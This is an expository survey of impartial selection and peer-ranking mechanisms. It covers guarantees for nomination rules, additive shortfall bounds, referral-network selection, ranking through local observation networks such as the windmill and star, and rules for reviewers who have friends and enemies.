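The combined rule guarantees 2105/3147, about 0.669. That is only a fifth of a percentage point more than 2/3, so the improvement matters mainly in theory, but Cembrano and colleagues still reported no better guarantee in 2025. It is not known whether any rule comes close to 3/4 in large groups.

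### A leader with many nominations

A candidate can be far ahead by having many nominations or by having many more than anyone else. The second kind of lead helps under the permutation rule, however many people each voter names. Under this rule, nobody has more nominations from people earlier in the random order than the winner does. So if a leader has Δ nominations and her rivals have at most s each, she is sure to win whenever more than s of her nominators come before her, which has probability (Δ − s)/(Δ + 1). For example, a leader with 200 nominations whose rivals have at most 20 wins at least 180 times in 201, but a leader with two whose rivals have one may win only one time in three.

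Without such a gap, the permutation rule's guarantee approaches 3/4 as the leader's vote count grows, even when each person can name any number of others, as Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014) proved in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*. It cannot go higher, because many rivals with half her support can always reduce the rule's performance as much as before. Limiting each person to one vote therefore helps less when the leader is popular.

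The random order causes this loss, because it often places the leader before many of her supporters. Bousquet and colleagues replace it with an order that puts popular people late. Their slicing rule uses a small number ε and works as follows:

1. Put each person in a sample with probability ε. People in the sample cannot win, and their votes count from the start.
2. Estimate everyone else's total by dividing her nominations from the sample by ε. With ε = 1/10, a person with 20 nominations from the sample has an estimated total of 200.
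3. Sort the people outside the sample into about 1/ε² slices of equal width, from the lowest estimates to the highest.
4. Go through the slices in that order, keeping one provisional winner throughout. In each slice, first count the votes of a random selection of members, taking each with probability 1 − ε. Hold back whoever now has the most counted nominations among those whose own votes are still uncounted, and count the votes of the rest of the slice. Then choose the provisional winner again.
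5. The provisional winner after the last slice gets the prize.

The rule is impartial because a person's slice depends only on the sample's votes, and her own votes count only after she can no longer win.

The leader almost certainly has a high estimate, so she lands in one of the last slices. If most of her supporters are in earlier slices, the rule has already counted their votes when her turn comes, and the winner must have nearly as many nominations as she does. If many of her supporters are instead in the same slice or a later one, they are almost as popular as she is. The random selection in step 4 then very probably leaves at least one of them uncounted while counting most of that person's own supporters, so somebody with nearly the maximum still wins.

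Bousquet and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 3ε, the winner has at least (1 − 5ε)Δ nominations. The winner's average number of nominations is therefore at least (1 − 8ε)Δ, and its ratio to Δ approaches 1 as ε shrinks. But a smaller ε means a smaller sample, and the estimates are reliable only if the leader has enough nominations to show up in it.

The number of nominations the leader needs does not depend on the size of the group, but it grows like 1/ε⁸. The proof assumes that ε is at most 1/8, and even at 1/8 it requires more than 38 billion nominations. Bousquet and colleagues did not try to keep the proof's constants small, and the rule may well do better than the proof shows. For a leader with 200 nominations, the theorem gives no guarantee, whereas the permutation rule with single votes has a guarantee of 74.9 per cent. If the leader has only two nominations, the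 slicing rule is useless in practice too, because a small sample will usually miss both her supporters.

### Measuring the shortfall in votes

Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, measure the loss as a difference instead of a ratio. The shortfall of a rule in groups of n people is the largest possible value of

Δ − ∑ᵢ fᵢ(G) · δ(i),

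the leader's nominations minus the winner's average. A shortfall of 50 is ruinous if the leader has 60 votes and minor if she has 1,000. This measure ignores the tiny cases that dominate the ratio. It also rewards a clear lead, because a rule without chance must choose the leader whenever she is ahead by more than the shortfall.

For single votes, Caragiannis and colleagues form a sample by drawing a person at random k times, with repeats allowed. The finalists are the people outside the sample whom someone in it nominated. The finalist with the most nominations from non-finalists wins. Finalists therefore cannot affect which of them wins, and nobody else can win.

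Votes can be lost in two ways. First, the finalists' own nominations are ignored, so the leader loses at most k votes, since there are at most k finalists. Second, she may not become a finalist, though this is likely only if she has few supporters. A larger sample makes the first problem worse and the second better. The total shortfall is at most 2(k − 1) + (n + 1)/(k + 1), which grows only like √n when k is of the order of √n. In a group of 400 with k = 14, this bound is about 53.

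Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that no rule of this type can keep its loss below the order of √n votes if people in the sample cannot change who is in it. If someone enters the sample with probability 1/√n or more and everyone else nominates her, she is barred from winning that often, and the rule loses about √n votes on average. If there is no such person and √n/2 people nominate one candidate, the sample misses all of those nominators at least half the time.

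A rule without any randomness can match this. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* uses two thresholds, t and a higher one, T. The organiser repeatedly finds the person with the most nominations among those whose votes still stand, deletes the vote she cast and updates the totals. This stops when everyone whose vote still stands has fewer than t nominations. The person with the most remaining nominations then wins if she has at least T, and otherwise nobody wins.

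The space between the thresholds makes the rule impartial. With a single threshold, a candidate's vote might lift a second person over the line, which would delete that person's vote, change a third person's total and eventually change the candidate's own result. If T is far enough above t, such a chain would require more nominations than the group can cast. The condition, when each person names at most k others, is

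½(T² + 3T + t − t²) > k(n + 2).

For 400 people with one vote each, t = 20 and T = 33 satisfy this condition. At most 20 people can have 20 or more of the 400 nominations, so the leader loses at most 19 votes to the deletions. If she has at least 52 votes, the organiser always awards the prize, and it goes to someone no more than 19 votes behind her. For example, if the leader has 200 votes, the winner is certain to have at least 181, whereas the permutation rule guarantees an average of only about 150.

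This does not contradict the theorem that rules without chance cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the leader's votes, because the rule awards no prize when the leader has two votes. In general, when each person casts one vote in a group of n people, the shortfall is at most √(8n) votes, which is 14 per cent of the group for 400 people and under 3 per cent for 10,000.

The guarantees weaken as ballots get longer. If each person may name up to about √n others, the bound for the two-threshold rule grows like n^(3/4). With unlimited ballots, every rule that doesn't use chance can fall short by n − 1 votes, which is no better than never awarding the prize.

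Randomness still helps when people can name any number of others. Caragiannis and colleagues have a random sample of the group choose the winner from everyone else, and the shortfall grows like n^(2/3)(ln n)^(1/3). In a group of a million, the bound is about 76,000 votes, which is tolerable if the leader has half a million. In a group of 400, it is about 315, so the permutation rule is the better choice.

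### Freedom to choose one winner or two

Cembrano and colleagues note that without chance, no rule for picking one or two winners can beat the one-half guarantee of Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm's two-direction rule. With chance, the best known guarantee for up to two winners is 2/3, and no rule can exceed 3/4.

The two-direction rule becomes less attractive as the number of places grows. With up to k places, it guarantees only 1/k of the top k people's combined total, since it never selects more than two people. The proved upper limit for rules that don't use chance is (k − 1)/k, so the gap between the rule's guarantee and that limit is wide when k is large.

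*Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2024) narrowed this gap with a rule that makes everyone a candidate in two small groups, arranged so that no two people share both. The people outside a group judge its candidates. If two people share a group, a vote from one for the other does not count there, but it counts in the nominee's other group. With 100 people and up to 50 winners, the rule guarantees that the winners' total is at least a quarter of the best possible, instead of a fiftieth. It also accepts numerical scores in place of nominations.

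### Picking out the top share

An organiser may want to know who belongs in the top fifth, for example, and not just select a group with many votes in total. Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2019) study this problem in *Incentive-Compatible Classification*. Each person reviews some of the others on a scale from −1 to 1, and each person's score is the average of the reviews she receives. A person is worthy if the share of people with strictly higher scores is less than s. A rule's quality is the share of people it classifies correctly minus the share it classifies incorrectly, in the worst case and for very large groups.

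Two rules that need no reviews are calling everyone worthy, which has a quality of 2s − 1, and tossing a coin for each person, which has a quality of 0. Calling nobody worthy is worse than either, because everyone in a group is worthy when all the scores tie.

If each person reviews only a negligible part of the group, an impartial rule can do better. The organiser selects anyone who would be worthy whatever reviews she wrote, rejects anyone who would be unworthy whatever she wrote, and tosses a coin for each of the others, who are borderline. A person who writes few reviews can change few other people's scores, so she is borderline only if she is very near the cut-off. But many people may tie there. If slightly fewer than the share s are clearly ahead and everyone else ties behind them, all those who tie are borderline, and the quality is about s.

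Babichenko and colleagues proved that this rule never does worse than s, and that no impartial rule does better than (1 + s)/2. For the top fifth, the best quality is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6, which means classifying 60 to 80 per cent of people correctly.

With unlimited reviews, one person can mark down everybody above her, and an impartial rule gains nothing from the reviews. The best quality it can achieve is then 2s − 1 if s is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the two trivial rules achieve. For the top four fifths, the reviews stop helping once one person may review 40 per cent of the group.

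### Chains of referral

A nomination sometimes counts for more people than the one who receives it. In a referral network, each arrow means that one person follows or cites another. A natural measure of a person's influence is the number of people who can reach her along the arrows, including herself. *Incentive Compatible Mechanism for Influential Agent Selection* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) calls this number her progeny.

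Suppose Ben and Chloe follow Ana, and five other people follow Ben. Ana's progeny is eight and Ben's is six. If Ben hides his link to Ana, her progeny falls to two and he comes first. His link adds him and all his followers to Ana's progeny, so he has far more to gain by hiding it than an ordinary voter has by withholding one vote.

Zhang and colleagues assume that people can hide links but not invent them, and that the network has no cycles. Their Geometric Mechanism first finds everyone who would have the largest progeny if she dropped all her own links. These people lie along a single chain of referrals. The one with the smallest progeny wins with probability 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on up the chain. In the example, Ben wins with probability 1/2, Ana with 1/4 and nobody with 1/4. The winner's average progeny, counting 0 when nobody wins, is 1/2 · 6 + 1/4 · 8 = 5, or five eighths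 of Ana's 8.

A person's chance of winning depends on how many of these potential leaders are among her own followers, direct or indirect. Hiding a link cannot reduce that number, so it cannot help her. The guarantee of 1/2 holds because every potential leader has at least half of the largest progeny, since otherwise the true leader would stay ahead without her. If there are m potential leaders, the true leader wins with probability 1/2ᵐ and the others together with probability 1 − 2/2ᵐ. The average progeny is therefore at least 1/2ᵐ + ½(1 − 2/2ᵐ) = 1/2 of the maximum.

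A large lead does not help here. Even if nobody could overtake the leader by hiding links, which makes her the only person on the list, she wins only half the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that no rule that is both truthful and fair can guarantee more than 1/(1 + ln 2), about 0.591. A rule is fair in this sense if the leader's chance of winning depends only on the size of the network, the set of potential leaders and the links among her own followers.

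When people can also invent links, earlier rules by Babichenko and others guarantee 2/3 in a single tree but only about 0.36 in a forest (a collection of separate trees).

| Nomination graph and task | Best known guarantee | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of nominations, one winner | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One nomination each, one winner | 2105/3147 ≈ 0.669 | 76/105 ≈ 0.724 over all group sizes, near 3/4 for large groups |
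| Leader's nominations grow without limit | approaches 1 | 1 |
| One nomination each, no chance, prize may be withheld | shortfall of at most √(8n) votes | open |
| Any number of nominations, no chance | shortfall of n − 1 votes | no smaller shortfall possible |
| Any number of nominations, up to two winners, no chance | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any number of nominations, up to two winners, with chance | 2/3 | 3/4 |
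| Top share s, few reviews per person | quality s | (1 + s)/2 |
| Top share s, unlimited reviews | quality 2s − 1 or 0, whichever is larger | the same |
| Referrals without cycles, links can only be hidden | 1/2 | 0.591 for fair rules |
| Forest of referrals, links can also be invented | about 0.36 | 4/5 |

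## What if people know only some of their peers?

Nominations are only as good as the voters' knowledge, and in a large group most people know only a few others well. An organiser may still be able to combine what each person knows into a full ranking, depending on who can judge whose quality (the observation network).

### Ranking people through their friends

Bloch and Olckers model an organiser who wants to rank a whole community, as a charity might rank households by need. Each person observes herself and her "friends", meaning her neighbours in the network. She can't put a number on their quality, but she can always tell which of any two of them has more. Friendship is mutual, and people care only about their own rank.

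The organiser asks everyone for all the comparisons they can make and must turn them into a ranking without ties. She cannot pay people, or exclude them for contradicting one another. A ranking is efficient if it agrees with every comparison that follows from honest reports, directly or through a chain. If one person reports that Ben beats Chloe and another that Chloe beats Dev, Ben must come above Dev. The organiser may order any remaining pairs as she likes, so where few people know one another, an efficient ranking can be far from the true one.

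DSIC is too much to ask here. Bloch and Olckers proved that even for three people who all know one another, no DSIC rule is efficient. They settle for ex post incentive compatibility, which means that honesty is best for each person as long as everyone else is honest, whatever the true order is. Let T be the truthful reports, T′ᵢ any other report that agent i might send, and ρᵢ her position counted from the bottom:

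ρᵢ(Tᵢ, T₋ᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ(T′ᵢ, T₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every T′ᵢ and every true order.

DSIC would require that nobody can gain by lying, even when the others lie. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all know one another, the true order is Ana, Chloe, Ben, and the organiser ranks each pair by a majority of the three reports. If Ana and Chloe are honest, they outvote any lie Ben tells. But if Ana falsely puts Ben above Chloe, Ben's report decides the order between him and Chloe, and he can rise from third to second by lying too.

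The weaker condition also allows collusion. If Ben and Chloe agree to report the order Chloe, Ben, Ana, both move up a place. Bloch and Olckers proved that no efficient rule for three people who all know one another can prevent such deals.

### Why two friends need a friend in common

A rule that is both efficient and ex post incentive compatible exists exactly when every two friends have a friend in common. To see why, suppose Ben and Chloe are friends, nobody else knows both of them, and they are the two weakest people in the community. If they agree on who is weaker, that person comes last. If each claims to be the better one, whoever is lying must still come last, or that person would have gained by lying. But the organiser can't tell which of them is lying, and they can't both be last. If a third person knows both, the organiser can ignore whichever report disagrees with the other two.

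This argument depends on last place being worse than second-last. If the two are equally bad, the organiser can put both Ben and Chloe at the bottom whenever they contradict each other. Bloch and Olckers show that it is then enough for every two people to be friends or have a friend in common. The two places are equally bad in a grant round with at least two unsuccessful applicants, since it makes no difference to them who came last.

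### A star, a ring and a windmill

Three networks of five people show what the condition requires.

| Network | Who knows whom | Links | Pairs that a third person can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Ana knows the other four, who know only her | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Ring | Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Chloe, Chloe knows Dev, Dev knows Eli, Eli knows Ana | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Windmill | Ana knows the other four, Ben knows Chloe, Dev knows Eli | 6 | 10 of 10 |

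In all three, honest reports would give a complete ranking, because any two people either know each other or have a friend in common. Ana can rank the other four in the star, but the star fails the condition because nobody else can confirm whether she is better than Ben. The ring also fails, because no two neighbours have a friend in common.

The windmill, two triangles that share Ana, passes. Chloe can check any dispute between Ana and Ben, Eli can check any dispute between Ana and Dev, and Ana can compare everyone else.

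Ana has a lot of power in the windmill because only she can compare Ben or Chloe with Dev or Eli. But she cannot use it to raise her own rank. If the others are honest, their reports already establish who is above her and who is below. If Ben is above her and Dev is below, Ben must be above Dev, and the organiser ignores Ana's comparison of them. If both are above her, she decides their order, but her own place stays the same. If her answers contradict the other reports, the organiser can trace the contradiction to her and put her last. She would contradict them, for example, by putting Ben above Dev and Dev above Chloe when everyone agrees that Chloe is above Ben.

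The windmill is also the sparsest network that always gives a complete ranking under such a rule. Someone with d friends can compare d(d − 1)/2 pairs of them. Ana, who has four friends, can make six comparisons, and each of the others can make one. That makes ten, exactly one for each pair of people. Everyone needs at least two friends, because a person with only one has no friend in common with that friend. Since d(d − 1)/2 grows faster than d, any further links allow the most comparisons when they all go to one person.

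For an odd number of people n, giving every pair a friend in common takes at least 3(n − 1)/2 links, and the only network with so few is the windmill, a set of triangles that share one person, the hub. For an even n, the minimum is 3n/2 − 1 links, and one of the triangles becomes a slightly larger group. A community of 101 people therefore needs only 150 of its 5,050 possible links, but its hub must judge 100 people. Spreading the judging more evenly takes far more links. If 100 people stand in a ten-by-ten grid and each knows everyone in her row and column, every pair has a friend in common and nobody judges more than 18 others, but the network has 900 links, compared with 149 for the windmill.

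When a network fails the condition, the organiser can try ignoring what people say about themselves. In the star, she can fix Ana's place in advance and let Ana rank the other four. More generally, if people fall into two groups with friendships only across the groups, each group can rank the other, as in a partition rule, although the order between the groups is then arbitrary.

This doesn't always work. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all know one another, Dev knows only Ana, and the true order from best to worst is Dev, Ben, Ana, Chloe. Ben's and Chloe's reports place Ana below Ben and above Chloe. If Ana honestly puts Dev first, she comes third. If she says that Dev is worse than Chloe, he drops to the bottom and she comes second.

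### What village networks can supply

Bloch and Olckers measured how much information real networks could provide, using survey data from villages in Karnataka, India, and neighbourhoods in Indonesia. In the largest connected part of each network, they counted the pairs of households for which some third household knows both.

| Average per network | India, 75 villages | Indonesia, 633 neighbourhoods |
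|---|---|---|
| Households | 199 | 53 |
| Share of households in the largest connected part | 95% | 51% |
| Share of possible links that exist | 5% | 36% |
| Pairs that a third household can compare | 37% | 70% |
| The same, using only links between households with a common friend | 27% | 63% |

The last row gives the share of pairs that the organiser can compare in an incentive-compatible way after dropping the links that fail the condition. In India, 5 per cent of the possible links are enough to compare over a quarter of all pairs. The much higher Indonesian figure excludes the half of households outside the largest connected part of the network.

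The number of links in a network is a poor guide to how much the organiser can learn from it. Bloch and Olckers compare an Indian network of 75 households with an Indonesian one of 69, each with 12 per cent of its possible links. In the Indian network, 62 per cent of pairs have some third household that can compare them, but in the Indonesian one only 33 per cent do. The Indian network has more households with very many links. The Indonesian one consists of tight groups with few links between them, and members of a tight group often compare the same pairs. Seven people who all know one another can make 105 comparisons of two others in the group, but these cover only 21 different pairs.

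The tendency to befriend similar people can both help and hinder ranking. A complete ranking requires comparisons between people who are next to each other in the true order, and similar people are more likely to share a friend who can compare them. But if high-ranked and low-ranked people hardly mix, nobody can compare the bottom of the high-ranked group with the top of the low-ranked group.

These figures show who could compare whom if friends judged each other perfectly, not how accurate real judgements are. The Indonesian data come from a field experiment that compared two ways of finding the poorest households: meetings where the community ranked its members by need, and a proxy-means test, which estimates a household's poverty from easily observed things such as its assets. Bloch and Olckers report that Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found in *Network Structure and the Aggregation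 of Information* (2016) that people knew much less about households that were socially more distant. The meetings also made fewer errors relative to the test in dense networks than in sparse ones.

This supports the assumption that knowledge is local, though the model assumes that people know nothing about anyone beyond their direct friends. The evidence is weaker on honesty, because people may find it harder to lie at a public meeting than in a private report.

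Local knowledge can be very accurate. Bloch and Olckers also describe an experiment in Maharashtra, India, in which Hussam, Rigol and Roth asked entrepreneurs to rank others in neighbourhood groups of four to six. The rankings predicted who would earn the most from extra capital better than a machine-learning algorithm using detailed survey data. However, Olckers and Walsh note that entrepreneurs favoured friends and family when loans were at stake.

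### Finding only the best person

An organiser with one prize doesn't need a full ranking. In *Self-Ratings and Peer Review*, an expanded version of her earlier *Identifying the Best Agent in a Network*, Baumann (2018) looks for a rule under which the best person wins in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation where nobody can gain by changing only her own report. Each person knows her own score and her neighbours' scores exactly. She sends the organiser a score for herself, called an application, and a reference for each neighbour.

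Baumann's crucial assumption is that nobody can misstate a score by more than a fixed amount, which is less than half the scale. She argues that people often have to support their claims with evidence, as when a referee must give examples to back up a criticism. Without a limit, no rule could achieve her aim, because everyone wants the prize equally whatever the true scores are, so a weak candidate could send exactly the same reports as a strong one.

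Under Baumann's rule, the best application wins. If several people claim full marks, the organiser picks the one whose worst reference is highest. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and nobody can misstate one by more than two points.

| Candidate | True score | Highest possible application | Lowest possible reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Ben | 8.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 8 | 4 |

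Ana and Ben both claim a 10, so applications alone would leave a tie. But Ana can mark Ben down to 6.5, and nobody can mark her below 7, so she wins. References alone would fail if all the candidates were weak, because everyone could then receive a 0. Applications and references fail in different cases, and together they always identify the best person if everyone knows everyone else, even when people lie, as long as the size of the lies is predictable.

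It does need the same limit for everyone. If Ben could get away with a lie of three points, he could mark Ana down to 6 and win.

When people know only some of the others, exaggerating as much as possible is still a dominant strategy, and the best person wins if everyone does so. But there are other equilibria. Suppose Ana and Chloe know only Ben, who is too weak to win, and both can claim full marks. Ben's references then decide which of them wins. He gains nothing from either result, so even without a grudge he could give the weaker one the better reference, and she would win.

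Baumann therefore adds a second assumption, partial honesty, under which people lie only if it raises their own chance of winning. Ben would now tell the truth, but so would the best candidate whenever she could win without exaggerating, and the runner-up could then overtake her by exaggerating. An extended rule prevents this by denying the prize to a front-runner unless she contradicts a neighbour or reports gaps so wide that she must be better than all her neighbours.

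Baumann proved that this rule always finds the best person if at least one person knows everyone and the others form separate groups within which everyone knows everyone else. The star and the windmill both meet this condition, but the proof does not cover the ring. The rule can do worse when people know more of their peers. If the four outer people in a star also form a ring among themselves, there is an equilibrium in which the best person sometimes has only a 50% chance of winning.

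The number of people who know a candidate can also affect her chances directly. Baumann and Dutta (2023) study candidates who may hold evidence about their neighbours' quality as well as their own. In one equilibrium, candidates reveal evidence against each other, and the organiser treats them differently according to how many neighbours they have.

### When everyone gains from a better winner

Ben is no longer indifferent if he benefits from a good choice, as a worker might when the firm promotes the most able colleague. In *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026), each person i receives a benefit αᵢ, between 0 and 1, for every unit of value that someone else produces with the prize. The organiser may also withhold some or all of the prize.

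Suppose Ana and Ben know each other's values, v_A and v_B, and α is 1/2 for both. If they agree on who is better, that person gets the prize. If each claims to be better, each gets it with probability 1/3, and nobody gets it with probability 1/3. When Ben claims to be better, Ana gets v_B/2 if she agrees and v_A/3 + v_B/6 if she disputes his claim. Disputing therefore changes her payoff by (v_A − v_B)/3, which is positive exactly when she is better.

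Makihara shows that at least two people must know everyone for a rule to find the best person whatever people believe about one another's values and reports. If only Ana knows everyone, Ben may believe that the best candidate is someone he doesn't know and that this person will win anyway. He then has no reason to correct a false report about the people he does know. With two people who know everyone, the organiser can use their reports alone and check one against the other.

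If people never send a report that could turn out worse for them than another report but never better, it is enough for one person to know everyone, as in the star and windmill networks.

Ex post incentive compatibility requires only that everyone has at least one neighbour, because the organiser can withhold the prize if any reports conflict, which hurts everybody. This requirement is weaker than Bloch and Olckers's common-friend condition because their organiser must always produce a ranking and so cannot make that threat. But under the threat, people may all repeat the same falsehood, because anyone who corrects it causes the prize to be withheld.

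If fewer than two people know everyone, the organiser can find the largest group in which two members know all the others, and give the prize to that group's best member. With n people and a group of size s, the winner ranks at worst n − s + 1 overall. The worst possible rank is third out of five for the windmill, and fourth for the star or the ring.

### Grants and papers

The organiser of a peer review decides who reads what, so Bloch and Olckers suggest giving a few central reviewers a large number of projects, as in the windmill. But reading a proposal doesn't make someone a specialist, and reviewers often know most about the people they have worked with. Olckers and Walsh point out that the network of conflicts of interest is the reverse of the observation network, because it shows who may not judge whom. In a small field, the same two people may be linked in both networks.

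Excluding one such pair can rule out many comparisons. Suppose the five people in the windmill are the only specialists in their field, and the organiser bars Ana and Ben from judging each other because they have written a paper together. This removes only one of six links, but the number of pairs that a third person can compare falls from ten to six. Nobody can now compare Ben with Dev or Eli, and no third person can settle a dispute between Ben and Chloe.

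If the organiser keeps the link, she has the knowledge but may not be able to trust it. The common friend who settles a dispute is reliable only if she doesn't care which of the two wins. Bloch and Olckers assume this is true, because in their model nobody cares about anyone else's rank. If the organiser replaces Ana with an outsider, she gets a more independent judge who probably makes more mistakes. Their model excludes such mistakes by assuming that every comparison is correct.

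Some methods treat expertise as a matter of degree. Olckers and Walsh describe one by Dhull and colleagues (2022), which weights each possible pairing of reviewer and paper by expertise. It then looks for the most accurate assignment in which no reviewer judges papers that compete with her own. The best-qualified reviewer of a paper is often working on the same problem, so this restriction may exclude her even if she has never met the author.

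## What if reviewers have friends and rivals whom the organiser can identify?

In a small field, anyone who knows two candidates well enough to settle a dispute between them may be a friend of one or a rival of the other. Bloch and colleagues ask when an organiser who knows these relationships can still get honest reports and always choose a deserving winner.

### What the agents know and want

In their model, all the agents know who deserves to win, but the organiser does not. Friendship and enmity are always mutual. Each agent tells the organiser which of the others deserve to win, and the organiser may withhold the prize.

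An agent's friends and enemies matter to her only when her own chance of winning is the same. She then prefers the outcome with the higher value of

w_f · (total chance of her friends) − w_e · (total chance of her enemies),

where w_f and w_e are positive weights. She therefore likes all her friends equally and dislikes all her enemies equally. She is as content with no winner as with an impartial winner.

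This formula does not depend on who deserves to win, which makes DSIC very demanding. An agent's preferences are the same whichever report is true, and any report might be true, so all her possible reports must be equally good for her. This means that she must not be able to change her own chance of winning, or to help her friends at her enemies' expense, by changing her report.

A partition rule is impartial but fails this test. If the coin tosses make Ana a judge while her friend Chloe and her enemy Ben become candidates, Ana will name Chloe even when only Ben deserves to win.

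Ignoring what reviewers say about their friends and enemies would not be enough. If Ana's friend Chloe is competing with Dev for the prize, Ana can help Chloe by voting against Dev, even though Dev is neither Ana's friend nor her enemy. The organiser therefore has to keep Ana's report out of every calculation that affects Chloe's chance of winning.

### Counting only the votes of impartials

Bloch and colleagues do this by calculating each agent's chance separately, using only the reports of that agent's own impartials. Let Iᵢ be the set of agent i's impartials. For any set of voters X, let P(X) be the set of agents whom all their own impartials in X call deserving. Agent i's chance of winning is

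gᵢ = 1 / |P(Iᵢ)| if i is in P(Iᵢ), and 0 otherwise.

A single "no" from any of agent i's impartials eliminates her. If she survives, the organiser counts the agents, including her, who have only "yes" votes from the impartials they share with her, and divides 1 by that number. The count includes any agent who shares no impartials with her.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are impartials of one another, and Ana and Ben deserve to win. If everyone is honest, the calculation is as follows.

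| Agent | Votes on the agent | Votes on the other two from shared impartials | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben yes, Chloe yes | Chloe says yes to Ben, Ben says no to Chloe | 1/2 |
| Ben | Ana yes, Chloe yes | Chloe says yes to Ana, Ana says no to Chloe | 1/2 |
| Chloe | Ana no, Ben no | not needed | 0 |

Ben would like Ana's 1/2 chance of winning as well as his own. If he says that Ana does not deserve to win, her chance falls to 0, but nobody receives the half she loses. Ben's chance stays at 1/2 because the rule calculates it using only Chloe's vote on Ana. Chloe has more power, since her "no" to Ana would make Ben certain to win. But Ana and Ben are both her impartials, so she would gain nothing from this.

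The rule is DSIC in every network for the same reason. An agent's report affects only the chances of her impartials, and she doesn't care about those.

Although each agent's chance of winning is calculated separately, the chances never add up to more than 1, so there is no risk of awarding more than one prize. Suppose p agents have a "yes" from every one of their impartials. Only these agents have any chance of winning. Each of them also passes the test in the others' calculations, because those use only some of the same votes. So each has a chance of at most 1/p, and the total is at most 1.

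The rule is also efficient if every two agents share an impartial:

Iᵢ ∩ Iⱼ ≠ ∅ for every two agents i and j.

If reviewers report honestly, each undeserving agent then has at least one shared impartial reviewer voting against them in every calculation. If z agents are deserving, each wins with probability 1/z.

Without shared impartials, the rule can choose an undeserving reviewer as often as the deserving one. Suppose Ana and Ben are each other's impartials, Chloe is a friend or enemy of both, and only Ana deserves to win. Chloe has no impartials, so nobody can vote against her. Ana and Chloe each win with probability 1/3, and otherwise nobody wins.

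### Letting enemies or friends vote

When there are few impartial reviewers, the organiser may have to rely on candidates' enemies or friends. Suppose the organiser withheld the prize whenever the votes eliminated every candidate. Ana, a reviewer, would then always vote against her enemies, because that could only reduce their combined chance of winning. She would always vote for her friends, because a "no" might waste a chance of winning that could have gone to one of them.

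Bloch and colleagues remove both motives by choosing one agent, k, in advance to receive all the leftover probability. In the version that uses enemies, only k's enemies vote, and each votes only on her own enemies. If Ana's "no" lowers her enemy Ben's chance of winning, the chance he loses goes to another of her enemies, possibly k. Her enemies' total chance stays the same, so she gains nothing.

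The formula for every agent i except k is the same as before, but with enemies in place of impartials and with Eᵢ ∩ Eₖ, the shared enemies of i and k, as the voters. Agent k gets 1 minus the others' total. This rule is always DSIC, and it is efficient if

Eᵢ ∩ Eⱼ ∩ Eₖ ≠ ∅ for every two agents i and j other than k.

The version for friends replaces each set of enemies with the corresponding set of friends, and its condition is Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ ∩ Fₖ ≠ ∅.

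Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are all friends, Dev is agent k, and Ana and Ben deserve to win. With honest reports, Ana and Ben each win with probability 1/2, as in the earlier example. If Ben votes against Ana, her 1/2 chance goes to Dev. If he falsely votes for Chloe, Ana's chance falls to 1/3 and Dev gets the other 1/6. Either way, Ben's friends have a combined 1/2 chance of winning.

When everyone is honest, Dev wins only if none of the other three is deserving. The rule is efficient but unfair to Dev, who loses to any other deserving agent even if he deserves the prize just as much. In a group where everyone is friends, any member can be agent k, so the organiser can treat them equally by drawing k at random before she reads the reports.

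This rule assumes that people like all their friends equally and dislike all their enemies equally. If Ana disliked Ben more than k, she would gain by voting against him. The rule that uses impartials does not need this assumption, because it gives her no influence over her friends or enemies.

To use one of these rules, an organiser needs to know only the network it relies on. For example, she can use the impartials' rule without knowing which of the other pairs are friends and which are enemies. Bloch and colleagues could not establish whether another efficient DSIC rule exists when all three conditions fail.

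### Friendly groups and hostile camps

They do have a complete answer for networks with structural balance, an idea that the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946. Their version has three requirements:

- A friend of a friend is a friend.
- An enemy of an enemy is a friend.
- A friend of an enemy is an enemy.

A bloc is a set of agents connected by chains of friendship or enmity to one another and to nobody else. Agents in different blocs are impartials. Because friends of friends are friends, each bloc consists of one or more groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Members of different groups in the same bloc are enemies. A bloc can have at most two groups, because with three, two enemies would share an enemy and would have to be friends.

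Bloch and colleagues proved that a balanced network of four or more agents has an efficient DSIC rule exactly when all the agents are friends or there are at least three blocs, such as research groups whose members are all friends.

| Candidates | Blocs | Efficient DSIC rule |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | yes, with friends' votes |
| Two groups that are enemies | 1 | none |
| Two groups that are impartials | 2 | none |
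| Two pairs of enemy groups | 2 | none |
| Three groups that are impartials | 3 | yes, with impartials' votes |
| Two groups that are impartials, and one person from neither | 3 | yes, with impartials' votes |

With three blocs, any two candidates belong to at most two of them, so everyone in a third bloc is an impartial of both.

To see why two groups are not enough, suppose Ana and Ben are in one group, Chloe and Dev are in the other, and the groups are impartials. Under a DSIC rule, neither Ana nor Ben can change their own chance of winning or the other's, so their combined chance depends only on what Chloe and Dev say. Likewise, Chloe and Dev's combined chance depends only on what Ana and Ben say.

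If everyone honestly says that only Ana deserves to win, an efficient rule must choose her. Ana and Ben's group must therefore be certain to win whenever Chloe and Dev say so, whatever Ana and Ben say. By the same argument, Chloe and Dev's group must be certain to win whenever Ana and Ben say that only Dev deserves it. But both pairs may say these things at once, and the two groups cannot both be certain to win a single prize.

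In effect, each group is a single candidate, so the two groups face the same problem as two people who nominate each other, and the limit is again one half. When their reports conflict in this way, the groups' chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one group has a chance of at most 1/2. That group has the same chance when everyone is honest and the only deserving candidate is one of its members. An organiser can reach this limit by tossing a coin to choose the winning group and letting a member of the other group pick the winner from it. A third group removes the problem because its members can decide between the other two without caring about the result.

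If the two groups are enemies, everyone cares which of them wins. Under a DSIC rule, a group that is certain to win with one set of reports is then certain to win with every set, so the organiser can't make the prize depend on which group has the deserving candidate.

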